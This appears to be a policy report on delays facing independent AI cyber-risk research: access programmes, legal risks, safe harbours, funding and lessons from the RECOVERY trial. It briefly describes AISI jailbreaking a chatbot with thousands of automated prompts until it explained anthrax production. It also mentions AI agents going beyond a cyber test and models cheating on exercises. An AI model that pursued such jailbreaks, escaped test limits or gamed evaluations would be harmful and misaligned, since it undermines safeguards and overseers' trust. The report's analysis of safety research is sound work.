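Universities and non-profits can apply to Anthropic as organisations, but the middle tier fits them poorly. Anthropic lists the evidence it wants from companies' in-house attack-testing teams, security firms of different sizes and government teams, but has no category for university laboratories. A laboratory that applied as an in-house team would have to document its university's security programme, for example with a recognised certificate or a paid bug bounty that had run for a year. It would also need background checks, university-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. A professor whose students work on their own laptops would have to reorganise the laboratory before applying.

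Approval can also end suddenly. Anthropic may withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and governments can intervene too. On the afternoon of 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company complied by cutting off every customer. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that it later restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations with the government's approval. A team studying either model would have had to stop that evening, whatever its funding.

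### Account bans and the law

Researchers who use ordinary accounts risk losing them. To test whether a model will help write malware, they have to send it the same requests that a criminal would. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws. Companies had already suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. A ban can end several studies at once if a researcher uses the same account for all of them.

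Breaking the terms may also lead to a lawsuit. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and allows injured companies to sue. A 2021 Supreme Court decision, *Van Buren v. United States*, narrowed the law and made it harder to treat a breach of terms alone as a crime. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. The policy may not cover much AI research, as the chief legal officer of the bug bounty company HackerOne explained in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. It concerns research into computer security flaws, which does not include testing whether a chatbot will help plan a burglary. Laws in other countries can be stricter. Britain's Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act in 1990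 without a defence for good-faith research.

Copyright law adds a smaller risk. US law forbids bypassing the technical locks that protect copyrighted works, including software. Security researchers have an exemption, and in 2024 the US Copyright Office considered a similar one for research on generative AI but declined to recommend it. Its main reason was that the obstacles researchers described, such as account bans, came from companies' control of their own platforms, not from copyright law.

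Longpre and colleagues describe how such risks slow research. Many researchers wait to see what happens to the first person who tries a new kind of test, then stay close to whatever proved safe. Some choose less sensitive questions, and others share their results only with a few friends. Longpre's group based this account on informal discussions among themselves and with their colleagues, so it can't show how many studies started late or by how much. Fear of bans may well prevent more studies than it delays, and measures of response time leave out studies that never start.

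### Proposals for a safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for two promises to researchers who followed the company's rules for reporting flaws. A legal safe harbour would protect these researchers only from lawsuits, and a technical safe harbour would protect them from losing their accounts. To keep criminals from posing as researchers, a company could let trusted universities or non-profits decide who qualified, which would also stop it from choosing its own critics, or it could give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

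In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour (*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, 2025). Three months later, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) made the case to American policymakers. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept reports of all kinds of AI flaws and include a safe harbour, and shared infrastructure to pass each report to everyone affected. The shared infrastructure could save the most time, because the same trick often works on several companies' models and a researcher who finds one must otherwise contact each company separately.

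Companies have adopted parts of this since February 2025, when Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research. Companies that join promise not to take legal action against researchers and to support them if someone else does. Joining is voluntary, and CyberScoop noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control of their own research programmes. In March, OpenAI (2026) began to accept reports of misuse and safety problems that are not conventional security flaws, which addresses one of the 2025 requests. Anthropic states that it supports researchers' right to publish, but its rules bar them from disclosing a flaw to anyone else without notice from the company.

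The approved-user programmes are also a partial technical safe harbour, since an approved tester can send requests that would get another user blocked. They don't protect researchers without approval, who need that protection most.

Legislators have done less. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* supported protection for outside researchers in June 2025. The state's main AI safety law, which followed that September, protects employees who report dangers but contains no safe harbour for outsiders. Companies can act without a law. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that they could publish explicit permission for testing and promise not to retaliate, as many software companies already do. Such a promise would cost little and could take effect within days, but it would have to cover account suspensions as well as lawsuits to be of much use.

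### Ethics approval and university contracts

University ethics boards review research that involves people. An experiment in which a model attacks simulated computers normally doesn't, so it may need no review, or only quick confirmation that none is required. A team needs approval if it times human experts on the same tasks, interviews victims or sends test phishing emails to hospital staff. Changes to an approved design usually need approval too, which can delay the work if a new model comes out mid-study.

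Most published waiting times for ethics review come from medical research, where hospital boards deal with drug trials and patient records. These times are a poor guide to how long review would take in a computer science department. The Forum's white paper gives no figures for ethics review or contracts, so their share of the delay in this field is unknown.

Contracts are harder to avoid, because the university usually has to sign them. Its lawyers check who pays if something goes wrong, whether the developer can delay publication and what happens to the data. For its Mythos models, Anthropic by default keeps prompts and answers for 30 days to monitor safety. This could rule out a study that uses confidential hospital records, and it lets Anthropic see how outsiders are testing its models. Anthropic's programme also accepts only one application per organisation, and an account administrator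 must submit it. Two laboratories at the same university may therefore have to agree on an application before either can start.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers and evaluators adopt standard terms, so that they spend less time negotiating each evaluation. This should help universities in particular, because their lawyers would need to study the terms only once.

### Why a small computing budget hides capability

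An AI agent attacks a system by trying something, reading the result and trying again. Each step uses tokens, so if the budget runs out after 40 steps and the attack needs 60, the team records a failure, although the model might have succeeded with more tokens. This is why AISI measured a much longer horizon with 50 million tokens per task than with its usual 2.5 million.

Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At the larger budget of 50 million tokens, one attempt therefore costs between $400 and $2,000 before any discounts, depending on the mix of input and output. Ten attempts at each of 100 exercises would cost between $400,000 and $2 million, or between $20,000 and $100,000 with AISI's smaller budget. Prices do fall, and Anthropic charged about three times as much per token when it introduced Mythos Preview. Anthropic offers scientists up to $20,000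 in free credits for their projects, which would buy only 10 to 50 of the 1,000 longer attempts, and it reviews applications once a month.

The number of attempts also matters because a model that usually fails may still succeed if it tries often enough. If a model succeeds in a fraction *p* of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 5%, this chance is 5% for one attempt, about 40% for ten and about 92% for fifty. A team with little money may see only the first figure, but the last is the one that matters to an attacker who can keep trying without being caught. Even ten failures in a row are statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%.

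More money alone would get most teams the computing power they need, since they can buy tokens as soon as they have an account. But teams that want to run or retrain large open-weight models themselves need specialised machines. According to the Forum, public computing for research is growing but is still a fraction of what industry has, and little of it suits this kind of testing.

### The European Commission's plan

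Most developers of the strongest models are outside the European Union, so European researchers and authorities depend on the decisions of foreign companies and governments. European governments had worried about this for months after Anthropic launched Mythos, and the temporary American export controls made it more urgent, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission announces new action plan to confront cybersecurity challenges*. The European Commission responded on 7 July with its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

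The main proposal on access is a European "Blueprint", which the Commission planned for the last quarter of 2026. It would set out how developers can give European organisations access to cyber-capable models, with criteria for each type of applicant and security conditions for those accepted. The Commission included researchers among the possible applicants, along with public authorities, security companies and operators of critical infrastructure. It also wants developers to give early notice of new access programmes, and it wants a plan for what the EU would do if a company or foreign government withdrew access.

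The Blueprint would be guidance and would put no new obligations on developers. The Record noted that the whole plan has no legal force, and *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described it as mostly recommendations that rely on negotiated access to American models. Shared criteria could still save time for a university that now has to work out each company's rules separately, but they would do little for a researcher whom a developer refuses.

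The Commission announced two other measures that sound similar but have different purposes. One is a secure platform for testing how AI can help defenders, also planned for late 2026. Participants must already have access to the models and must pay their own costs. The other is a European centre of expertise for evaluating AI models, including their cyber risks. The Commission expects to support its creation in 2027. If cyber task horizons keep doubling every 4.7 months, then compared with when the plan appeared, they will be more than twice as long by the start of 2027 and about 14 times as long by the end of that year.

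The Commission itself has stronger powers, but a university cannot use them. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to demand access to the most advanced general-purpose models and to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

### The developers' reply

Developers answer that wide access to dangerous capabilities creates its own risks. A model that writes working exploits for a researcher will also write them for anyone who steals the researcher's password. Anthropic said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. It also said it knew of no developer with safeguards strong and precise enough to make Mythos-level capabilities available to everyone.

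Deeper access brings further risks. A researcher who can test the safety filters separately from the model may find ways around them that would help criminals if the findings leaked. Outsiders can also use the probabilities behind a model's answers to work out parts of its design, which the developer wants to keep from competitors. Charnock and colleagues think that existing precautions can probably contain these risks. A developer can keep the model on its own servers, give evaluators a controlled interface and time-limited accounts, and record everything they do. But these precautions take staff time, so a developer that can supervise five outside teams may not have enough staff to supervise fifty.

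The 2026 incident at AISI, in which AI agents went beyond a cyber test, strengthens the developers' argument. If a well-funded government institute can lose control of a test, so can a small laboratory with poor network controls. Anthropic's demand for limits on outgoing traffic therefore seems reasonable, even if it delays some universities. It is harder to defend the lack of a suitable application category for researchers who meet the same security conditions as a company.

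Restrictions also lose much of their value over time. Open-weight models have been catching up with closed ones on cyber tasks within 4 to 7 months, and in June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. If open-weight models keep catching up at this rate, a researcher denied access in June may be able to download a comparable model around the end of the year, and so may attackers.

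## The view that teams must be in place before a threat appears

A team that already has staff, signed agreements with developers and working test software can start on a new threat the day it notices one, because it has already done most of the waiting for money and access. People who hold this view think faster grants address the wrong problem. Even if a foundation pays within two weeks, the study still starts months late if the recipient then has to hire people.

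Much of the preparation can't be rushed. Senior staff in Britain often have to give three months' notice, and security clearance can take longer. New staff then have to build test exercises, time human experts on them and find the mistakes. If hiring takes four months and the first exercises another three, the cyber task horizon will almost triple over those seven months, assuming it doubles every 4.7 months.

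In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Egan, Michaels and Withers apply this reasoning to the US government. They argue that many of the best responses to an AI threat, such as stronger defences for critical infrastructure, lie outside AI and take time to build. The government therefore needs people who can recognise a dangerous capability early, and plans, written in advance, that set out which legal powers it could use. A new federal rule typically takes two to three years, whereas the length of software task that AI models could complete nearly tripled in the 180 days between President Trump's order for an AI Action Plan and its delivery.

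These examples show that governments are slow, but they are weaker evidence that a larger team of evaluators would speed them up, because better evidence about a model doesn't shorten the time it takes to make a rule. Plans also go out of date. The US government published its National Cyber Incident Response Plan in 2016 and did not substantially revise it for eight years.

A body set up before a threat appears can still respond slowly. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major cyber incidents, completed only three large investigations. Its members worked part-time, it had few resources, and it relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily. Its report on a May 2023 Microsoft breach came out in April 2024. Egan and her co-authors want a similar board for AI with full-time members and the power to demand documents.

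### Permanent teams on core funding

Britain's AISI is probably the best-equipped public team of this kind. It receives £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to national computing resources worth over £1.5 billion, and leading developers let it test models before release.

AISI also has tools ready. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four AISI experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they used a custom program to send it thousands of automated prompts until it answered. The same team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. A team that had to write its own program first would need much longer. AISI gives away some of its software, including Inspect, a tool for running evaluations, so other teams can save some of that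 time.

AISI released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model in April 2026. It was the only government organisation outside the United States with access for safety testing. AISI may have had the model before the announcement, so the testing may have taken longer than six days. Because the arrangement was already in place, officials and security experts had the findings within a week of the announcement. A team that applied for a grant on the day of the announcement would have been waiting until September at best.

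The American counterpart has had similar access with much less money. The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set it up in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and renamed it again in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024 that let it test their models before release. The agreements are voluntary, and Egan and colleagues report that one developer received legal advice against working with the government on tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers.

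Part of CAISI's early money came from outside its core funding. In July 2024, a federal technology fund promised it $10 million, and agencies usually have to repay the fund's grants within five years. Since then, officials and legislators have proposed very different budgets.

| Yearly amount | What it is |
|---|---|
| About $10 million | CAISI's allocation for fiscal 2026 |
| $20 million | What a House bill would authorise for fiscal 2027 to 2032 |
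| $28 million | The administration's request for fiscal 2027 |
| $59.2 million | The CNAS estimate for a centre with 100 staff |
| About $88 million | AISI's budget, for comparison |
| $100 million | A proposed amendment to the House bill, later withdrawn |

The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many top technical experts CAISI could hire. If the bill passes, it will only authorise the money, and Congress will still have to provide it separately each year. The administration has asked to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million, according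 to Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026).

The CNAS estimate for a permanent team assumes a salary of $190,000 per employee, plus 80% for benefits and overheads, or $342,000 in total. One hundred employees cost $34.2 million. The estimate also includes $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million for computing.

The computing budget looks small. It would pay for testing two to twelve models a year on 100 cyber exercises, with ten attempts at each, assuming the price of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 and AISI's larger token limit. That would leave nothing for testing biological or other dangers.

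### How smaller organisations compare

Few non-profits could pay for even a tenth of such a centre. At the CNAS rate, a team of ten costs $3.4 million a year, excluding computing costs. The Common Good Cyber Fund expected to award at least $3.5 million in 2026 across all its grantees. Public figures on the staff and reserves of non-profit AI evaluators are scarce, so it is hard to tell how many have a team that could drop its current work for a month.

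Think tanks in general seem to be losing the money that would let them have teams in place before a threat appears. Many in richer countries have long relied on unrestricted funding, but philanthropies are moving towards smaller grants for particular projects, according to the Center for Global Development's *The “Triple Threat” Facing Think Tanks*. That account came out of a training event and mostly concerns international development think tanks, so AI organisations may be doing better.

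A researcher on a project grant has promised the funder a particular result, and if a new threat appears halfway through, must ask for permission to change course or study the threat unpaid. With core funding, a director can reassign people the same day. The Center for Global Development suggests that think tanks raise core funding through donations, membership fees and training courses. An AI evaluator could also sell tests to developers, but it would then depend on the companies it evaluates.

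The United States has 44 federally funded research and development centres, a model between a government office and a non-profit. They work on long-term problems for the government and have access to data that ordinary contractors do not get. One of them, run by the non-profit MITRE, already supports a national cybersecurity centre. Egan and colleagues suggest using the MITRE-run centre to find AI experts whom CAISI has trouble hiring, although they think the government also needs experts of its own.

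### The RECOVERY trial

Medicine has a much better record of what preparation can achieve. RECOVERY, a British trial of treatments for patients in hospital with COVID-19, enrolled its first patient ten days after its investigators began writing the protocol. Sandercock, Darbyshire and colleagues (2022), in *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial*, report that drafting began on 9 March 2020, the application for approval followed on 13 March and the first patient enrolled on 19 March. *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality* gives nine days from application to first patient, rather than the six days between those dates.

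The trial's most important early finding was about dexamethasone, a steroid doctors already used for other illnesses. Recruitment for that comparison ended on 8 June, by which time 11,303 patients had joined the trial, according to *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective*. On 16 June, the investigators announced that the drug reduced deaths, mostly among patients who needed a ventilator or oxygen.

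The process took 99 days: ten to set up the trial, 81 to recruit patients and eight to produce the result. The response took about five and a half months from the first sign of the threat, when a new virus appeared in China at the end of 2019. Setting up the trial took only a small part of that time, but a slower setup would have missed much of the first wave. Recruitment passed 400 patients a day in April and had fallen steeply by June.

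RECOVERY is sometimes thought of as a trial with a protocol approved in advance, but its investigators wrote the protocol during the emergency. They had other things ready:

- The design was decades old. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* traces it to ISIS-2, a heart attack trial of the 1980s that asked so little of doctors that busy hospitals could take part.
- The National Health Service (NHS) already employed research staff in its hospitals. On 16 March the health department told those on public research funding to put national COVID-19 studies first, as *Impacts of COVID-19 on clinical research in the UK* records.
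- A standing research centre in Oxford contributed money, according to *Rapid research response to the COVID-19 pandemic*. The same centre supported vaccine researchers who were working on human coronaviruses before the new one appeared.
- The NHS and national registries already collected data on patients. The trial team could link these records to its own, so overworked doctors did not have to report everything themselves.

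Other obstacles disappeared only because the government removed them. *How COVID-19 has changed medical research funding* describes how regulators cut approval times from months, and sometimes years, to days. The health secretary also issued a legal notice that required the NHS to share confidential patient data for COVID-19 work. Readiness therefore only partly explains the fast start, since even a well-prepared team would have started much later under the usual rules.

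### A trial kept in hibernation

British researchers had tried approving a protocol in advance several years earlier. After the 2009 flu pandemic, a public funder invited proposals for pandemic research and supported eight studies. One was a trial of low-dose steroids, which Whitham, Brittain and colleagues (2013) called "off the shelf" in *Randomised trials during a public health crisis, such as pandemic flu*. They planned to finish setting it up by the end of 2013, then leave it dormant until the next pandemic.

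Brittain, Meakin and colleagues (2015), in *Conducting a randomised trial during an influenza pandemic*, report that the ASAP trial had approvals for 40 hospital sites. It was supposed to enrol its first patient within four weeks of activation and all 2,200 patients within about six more weeks. Staff checked every year that each site was still interested and able to take part, and that the trial still complied with current rules.

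RECOVERY, a trial written from scratch in 2020, started faster than the dormant ASAP trial was planned to. The comparison is a little unfair, since ASAP's four weeks were an upper limit and its researchers had to prepare supplies of the trial medicine. But it suggests that the stored protocol mattered less than the experienced staff, the hospital network and the regulators' willingness to hurry. The work on ASAP was probably not wasted, since one of its researchers, Wei Shen Lim, later helped lead RECOVERY, which also tested a steroid, dexamethasone.

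*Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered* reports that in Australia, thirteen organisations had formed a partnership before the pandemic and activated their research platform on 13 January 2020. That was eight weeks before anyone started writing the RECOVERY protocol. However, Australia had far fewer patients in hospital that spring, and a treatment trial needs patients to produce a result.

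### What carries over to AI testing

An AI team could copy a good deal of this.

| Stage | What helped RECOVERY | What an AI team could prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Getting money | Funds from a standing research centre | Core funding or a reserve |
| Getting access and permission | Decisions within days, a legal notice on patient data | Signed agreements with developers, ethics approval for a whole class of tests |
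| Doing the study | A simple design, research staff already in hospitals | Exercises and software that work with any new model |
| Checking it | An independent committee that met every two weeks | Reviewers who see results as they arrive |
| Delivering it | A result that doctors could use at once | Named contacts at the agencies that issue warnings |

The most useful part of RECOVERY is probably its flexible protocol, which let investigators add or drop treatments without designing a new trial. A protocol for AI tests could likewise specify the exercises, the number of attempts and the token limit, but leave the model's name blank. If an ethics board approved it in that form, the team would not need new approval for each model.

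Checking results during the study also saves time. RECOVERY's monitoring committee first met on 31 March, when the trial had only 151 patients. Two statisticians ran the analyses independently before each meeting and compared their results, so most of the mistakes they found could be corrected before the end. The committee's members were unpaid, which was feasible in a national emergency but would be a lot to ask for every new AI model.

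Other parts are harder to copy. RECOVERY measured deaths within 28 days, which remains a valid measure from one month to the next. Cyber exercises become too easy, and models sometimes cheat on them, so an AI team has to keep replacing its measure. A yearly check like ASAP's would be too infrequent, because a dormant set of exercises could be useless by the time someone activated it. British ministers could also order the NHS to share data, whereas a university that wants access to a model usually has to persuade a private company.

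Prioritising studies like RECOVERY held up other research. The clinical research network stopped setting up new and ongoing studies at NHS sites unless they were national COVID-19 priorities. This was reasonable in a pandemic, but a university that treated every new AI model as an emergency would struggle to finish its other work. RECOVERY is a famous success, but it was one of 95 COVID-19 studies given national priority. Few of the others are as well known, though they could draw on the same hospitals and research staff.

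### Research sprints

Some researchers try to save time at the last stage by working with officials from the beginning. The University of Oxford's Agile Initiative runs "sprints" in which academics and policymakers study a current policy problem together. The Initiative's *Organising research differently* describes a sprint with Natural Resources Wales, the Welsh environmental agency. The agency was unsure whether to keep its Area Statements, which turn national environmental goals into local plans.

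The team left its research questions open at the start. One member, a policy liaison, talked with agency staff every week, so officials heard about findings as they emerged and could redirect the work. According to the researchers, the evidence contradicted a common belief that Area Statements had failed, contributed to a redesign, and helped the agency avoid a year-long pause in its policy work. This is the participants' own assessment, though agency staff support it in their comments.

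The sprint took a year, and the researchers describe their experience as "less about speed" than about letting research and policy develop together. A year is quick enough for slow-moving environmental policy, but developers would release several generations of AI models during an equally long study of AI-enabled attacks. The liaison role would still be worth copying, because an official who has followed a study from the start can act on an early finding without waiting for the final report.

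Such a role costs money that ordinary projects rarely have. The Oxford team acknowledges that its work depended on dedicated time and institutional support, and worries that only rich programmes could end up working this way. In AI security, researchers who talk with an agency every week may also hesitate to publish something that embarrasses it.

### Rapid evidence services

Governments can also get answers quickly by keeping researchers on call. Britain's Foreign Office pays for a service called Knowledge for Development and Diplomacy (K4DD), whose researchers summarise existing evidence when officials ask a question. Avis, Ball and colleagues (2026) report in *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools* that K4DD aims to deliver within one to two months. The products they studied took between one and twenty days of research. Some services elsewhere complete very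 short reviews within days.

Twenty research days are four working weeks, so part of a two-month delivery time presumably goes to agreeing on the question, finding a free researcher and checking the text. Letting officials choose a ready-made question format and a reviewer in advance might save more time than having researchers read faster. K4DD has also tried AI tools for parts of the research.

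To save time, a rapid review may leave out relevant studies or assess their quality less thoroughly. A bigger problem for new threats is that a review depends on existing research. A service like K4DD can draw on years of studies if officials ask how hospitals usually recover from ransomware, but if they ask what a model released last week can do to a hospital, there may be nothing to summarise except the developer's own report. A rapid evidence service is therefore most useful alongside a team that can run new tests.

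### The Key Updates

The International AI Safety Report also summarises existing research, but on a much larger scale. The first edition came out on 29 January 2025. Its writers found the field was changing too quickly for a yearly publication, so they began issuing shorter Key Updates between editions. The first update, on 15 October, covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. The second, on 25 November, covered technical safeguards and risk management. The next full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, followed on 3 February 2026.

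The updates cut the average age of the latest publication during that period from about six months to a little over three. Evenly spacing the same publications would have cut it to about two months, but more than eight months passed before the first update.

These averages make the updates look somewhat better than they are, because each update covers only part of the subject. An official interested in safeguards had to wait ten months for the November update. The updates also take time from experts who could be working on the next full edition or their own research. But they don't require a new organisation. The writers and reviewers were already in place, and readers already knew the terms and the main findings, so an update could begin with what had changed.

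### Idle capacity

A team kept ready for emergencies may have little to do between them. This objection is strongest for rare events such as pandemics. According to *Clinical trials and their impact on policy during COVID-19*, an EU-funded trial platform for intensive care was running before COVID-19 but had trouble attracting hospitals, because pandemic preparation did not feel urgent and other studies paid better.

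AI evaluators are less likely to run out of work, since developers release important new models every few months, but they may have too much of it. A team that has committed all its people to planned evaluations will be no faster than a team without core funding when something unexpected happens. To respond quickly, a director has to leave some staff time unassigned or decide beforehand which projects can stop, though either choice looks wasteful in a quiet year.

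Core funding also removes an outside check on what the team studies. A grant panel may be slow, but it asks whether the research is worth doing. A permanent team with secure salaries can spend years on a subject it likes and overlook a new threat. Funders can limit this risk by reviewing the team every few years instead of approving each project.

### Dependence on one government or donor

The American centre shows how much a permanent public team depends on the government that funds it. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), by November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. The government had hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials said the centre had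 recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its parent, NIST, had already lost about 420 employees by May 2025 but did not specify how many worked on AI.

Critics fear the White House could soften or suppress findings the industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The centre may still be giving officials useful evidence quickly, but nobody outside the government can tell without publications.

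AISI has been more stable. It was founded under Rishi Sunak and has continued under Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham, to whom its directors addressed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) in November. In October the government announced another £120 million for it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. However, AISI shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. It has no power to regulate developers, so a change of policy by the government or Anthropic could reduce its access.

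Private donors are no safer, as the collapse of FTX showed. A non-profit with several funders is better protected, but it has to satisfy all of them, and its staff spend more time on applications and reports. One large core grant lets a team respond faster, but the team could lose most of its funding if the donor leaves.

### Loss of staff to better-paying laboratories

Public teams and the companies they test compete for the same people. At AISI, staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000, or about $195,000. The best-paid post under AI evaluations in NIST's budget submission for fiscal 2025 paid $164,000. In November 2025, OpenAI offered between $200,000 and $370,000, plus shares, for a similar job on its evaluation team. The Star reports that many AISI employees gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages to work there, and that some call it a "tour of duty".

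The phrase suggests that they don't plan to stay long. These pay gaps do not show how many people leave, but even moderate turnover would weaken a team that is supposed to be ready. If employees stayed two years on average and each vacancy took four months to fill, one post in seven would be empty at any time. If they stayed four years, it would be one in thirteen. New employees also need time to learn the tests, and a team may lose the only person who understands a particular tool.

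Movement between companies and institutes has advantages too. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, both worked at OpenAI, so they know how a developer builds and tests its models. But an evaluator who hopes to join a developer next year has a reason to judge it leniently. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute, at considerable cost to himself. An institute can more easily require an investor to sell a stake than stop its staff from thinking about their next job.

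Higher pay would help, and the extra cost would be small for a government, though large for a research institute. The CNAS plan includes 65 evaluators, scientists and information security specialists. Paying each of them $370,000, the top of OpenAI's range, would raise the centre's yearly cost from $59.2 million to about $80 million, assuming the same allowance for benefits and overheads. The government would also have to change its pay rules, because the plan's $190,000 salaries are already close to the top of the ordinary federal scale.

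## The view that speed costs too much accuracy

A team that has money, access to models and experienced staff can still publish something false. People who argue for caution think weeks of review and rechecking are worthwhile, because officials who act on a false warning can do real damage. For example, a hospital that disconnects its network to avoid an attack that never comes still has to postpone surgeries.

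False warnings are a particular problem when real threats are rare, because even a small error rate among many harmless signs produces a lot of them. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of every 100 first signs point to a real threat, and that a quick study recognises 90% of real threats but also leads to a warning for 10% of harmless signs. For every 100 signs, the team will issue 4.5 correct warnings and 9.5 false ones, so about two warnings in three will be wrong. If a slower study cuts that 10% to 2%, the team will issue only 1.9 false warnings, or three in ten of the total.

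Each false alarm also reduces trust. A ministry that called an emergency meeting over a mistaken report will hesitate to call another, and a small non-profit with little besides its reputation may not get another chance to be heard.

Haste can also lead researchers to choose their questions from the news. If a funder wants results within weeks, they will tend to propose studies of whatever was in the headlines that month. A danger that builds gradually over two years will be harder to get funded, because no single event draws attention to it.

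Finally, attackers can learn from the same reports as defenders. For a flaw in a product, coordinated disclosure reduces this risk by giving the vendor time to fix it before the details are published. But when the threat is a new way of using AI in an attack, there may be no vendor to warn. Having a language model write ransomware, for example, isn't a flaw that a patch can fix, so researchers can't make it safe to publish the details by waiting for one.

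### Hurried research on COVID-19

The best evidence on hurried research comes from medicine. *Waste in covid-19 research*, a *BMJ* editorial by Glasziou, Sanders and Hoffmann (2020), described a large number of poor studies within months of the outbreak. Researchers had registered 145 trials of hydroxychloroquine, a heavily publicised malaria drug. Of these trials, 32 planned to enrol 100 patients or fewer, and 10 had no control group.

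A trial of that size can rarely show whether a drug saves lives. If it has 50 patients in each group and one in ten would normally die, researchers can expect five deaths per group. A drug that prevented a fifth of deaths would save one patient, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

*Exploring trial publication and research waste in COVID-19 randomised trials* describes similar faults across thousands of trials, including needless duplication and a failure to conceal which treatment the next patient would get. In February 2021 a systematic review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, concluded that hydroxychloroquine had little or no effect on deaths and that researchers should stop testing it. *The scientific chaos phase of the great pandemic* reports that investigators abandoned 17.3% of the treatment trials in the first surge. It calls the rush to test the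 same drugs a "hype train phenomenon" and suggests that a lack of coordinating institutions caused it. Researchers worldwide ran small, competing trials of drugs that were in the news, which supports the worry about headlines.

It is harder to say how much of the waste came from speed. In 2009 Glasziou and Iain Chalmers estimated that about 85% of spending on medical research was wasted, when most studies followed the usual slow procedures. A small trial is no more informative if its investigators take a year to plan it, and the RECOVERY trial was both fast and very large. Many of the hydroxychloroquine teams could have learned more by joining a bigger trial, which would have required coordination more than time.

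### How preprints changed before publication

Preprints can be used to test more directly what a reader loses by not waiting for peer review. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared 184 preprints in biology and medicine with the journal articles they became, all published by 30 April 2020. Four people compared the two versions of the abstracts and graded each change in meaning. They counted a change as major if a main conclusion became distinctly different, and as minor if the authors had only adjusted, softened or strengthened it.

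| Largest change in the abstract | COVID-19 papers | Other papers |
|---|---|---|
| No meaningful change | 24.1% | 36.1% |
| Minor change | about 59% | about 57% |
| Major change to a main conclusion | 17.2% | 7.2% |

A main conclusion therefore changed in about one in six of these COVID-19 preprints. But most of the major changes left the paper's overall message intact, and a main conclusion contradicted the earlier version in only one of the 184 pairs.

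The percentages correspond to 15 of 87 COVID-19 papers and 7 of 97 others. With such small numbers, chance alone could produce a difference close to this one, so the study is weak evidence that the emergency made preprints less reliable.

The sample probably makes preprints look better than they were, because it left out any that every journal had refused. Only 4% of COVID-19 preprints had reached a journal by the end of April 2020, and these were presumably among the stronger ones. The study also measured how much authors changed their abstracts, not how often the abstracts were wrong. Reviewers can miss errors, and some journals were hurrying their reviews of COVID-19 papers. Brierley and colleagues note that two studies of clinical research, including *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints* (Oikonomidi, Boutron and colleagues, 2020),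 found that some preprints and their published articles reported different outcomes.

Some bad work also passed peer review. *Open science saves lives* examined 29 COVID-19 papers that had been withdrawn or had received a formal warning from editors, including both peer-reviewed articles and preprints.

These figures are only a rough guide to AI security. Developers change the models they offer faster than a virus changes, so a conclusion about a model may differ between preprint and journal because the model itself has changed. The journal version may then be just as accurate as the preprint but much less useful.

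### The ransomware that came from a university

On 26 August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Its researchers had come across the program on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for antivirus programs to scan.

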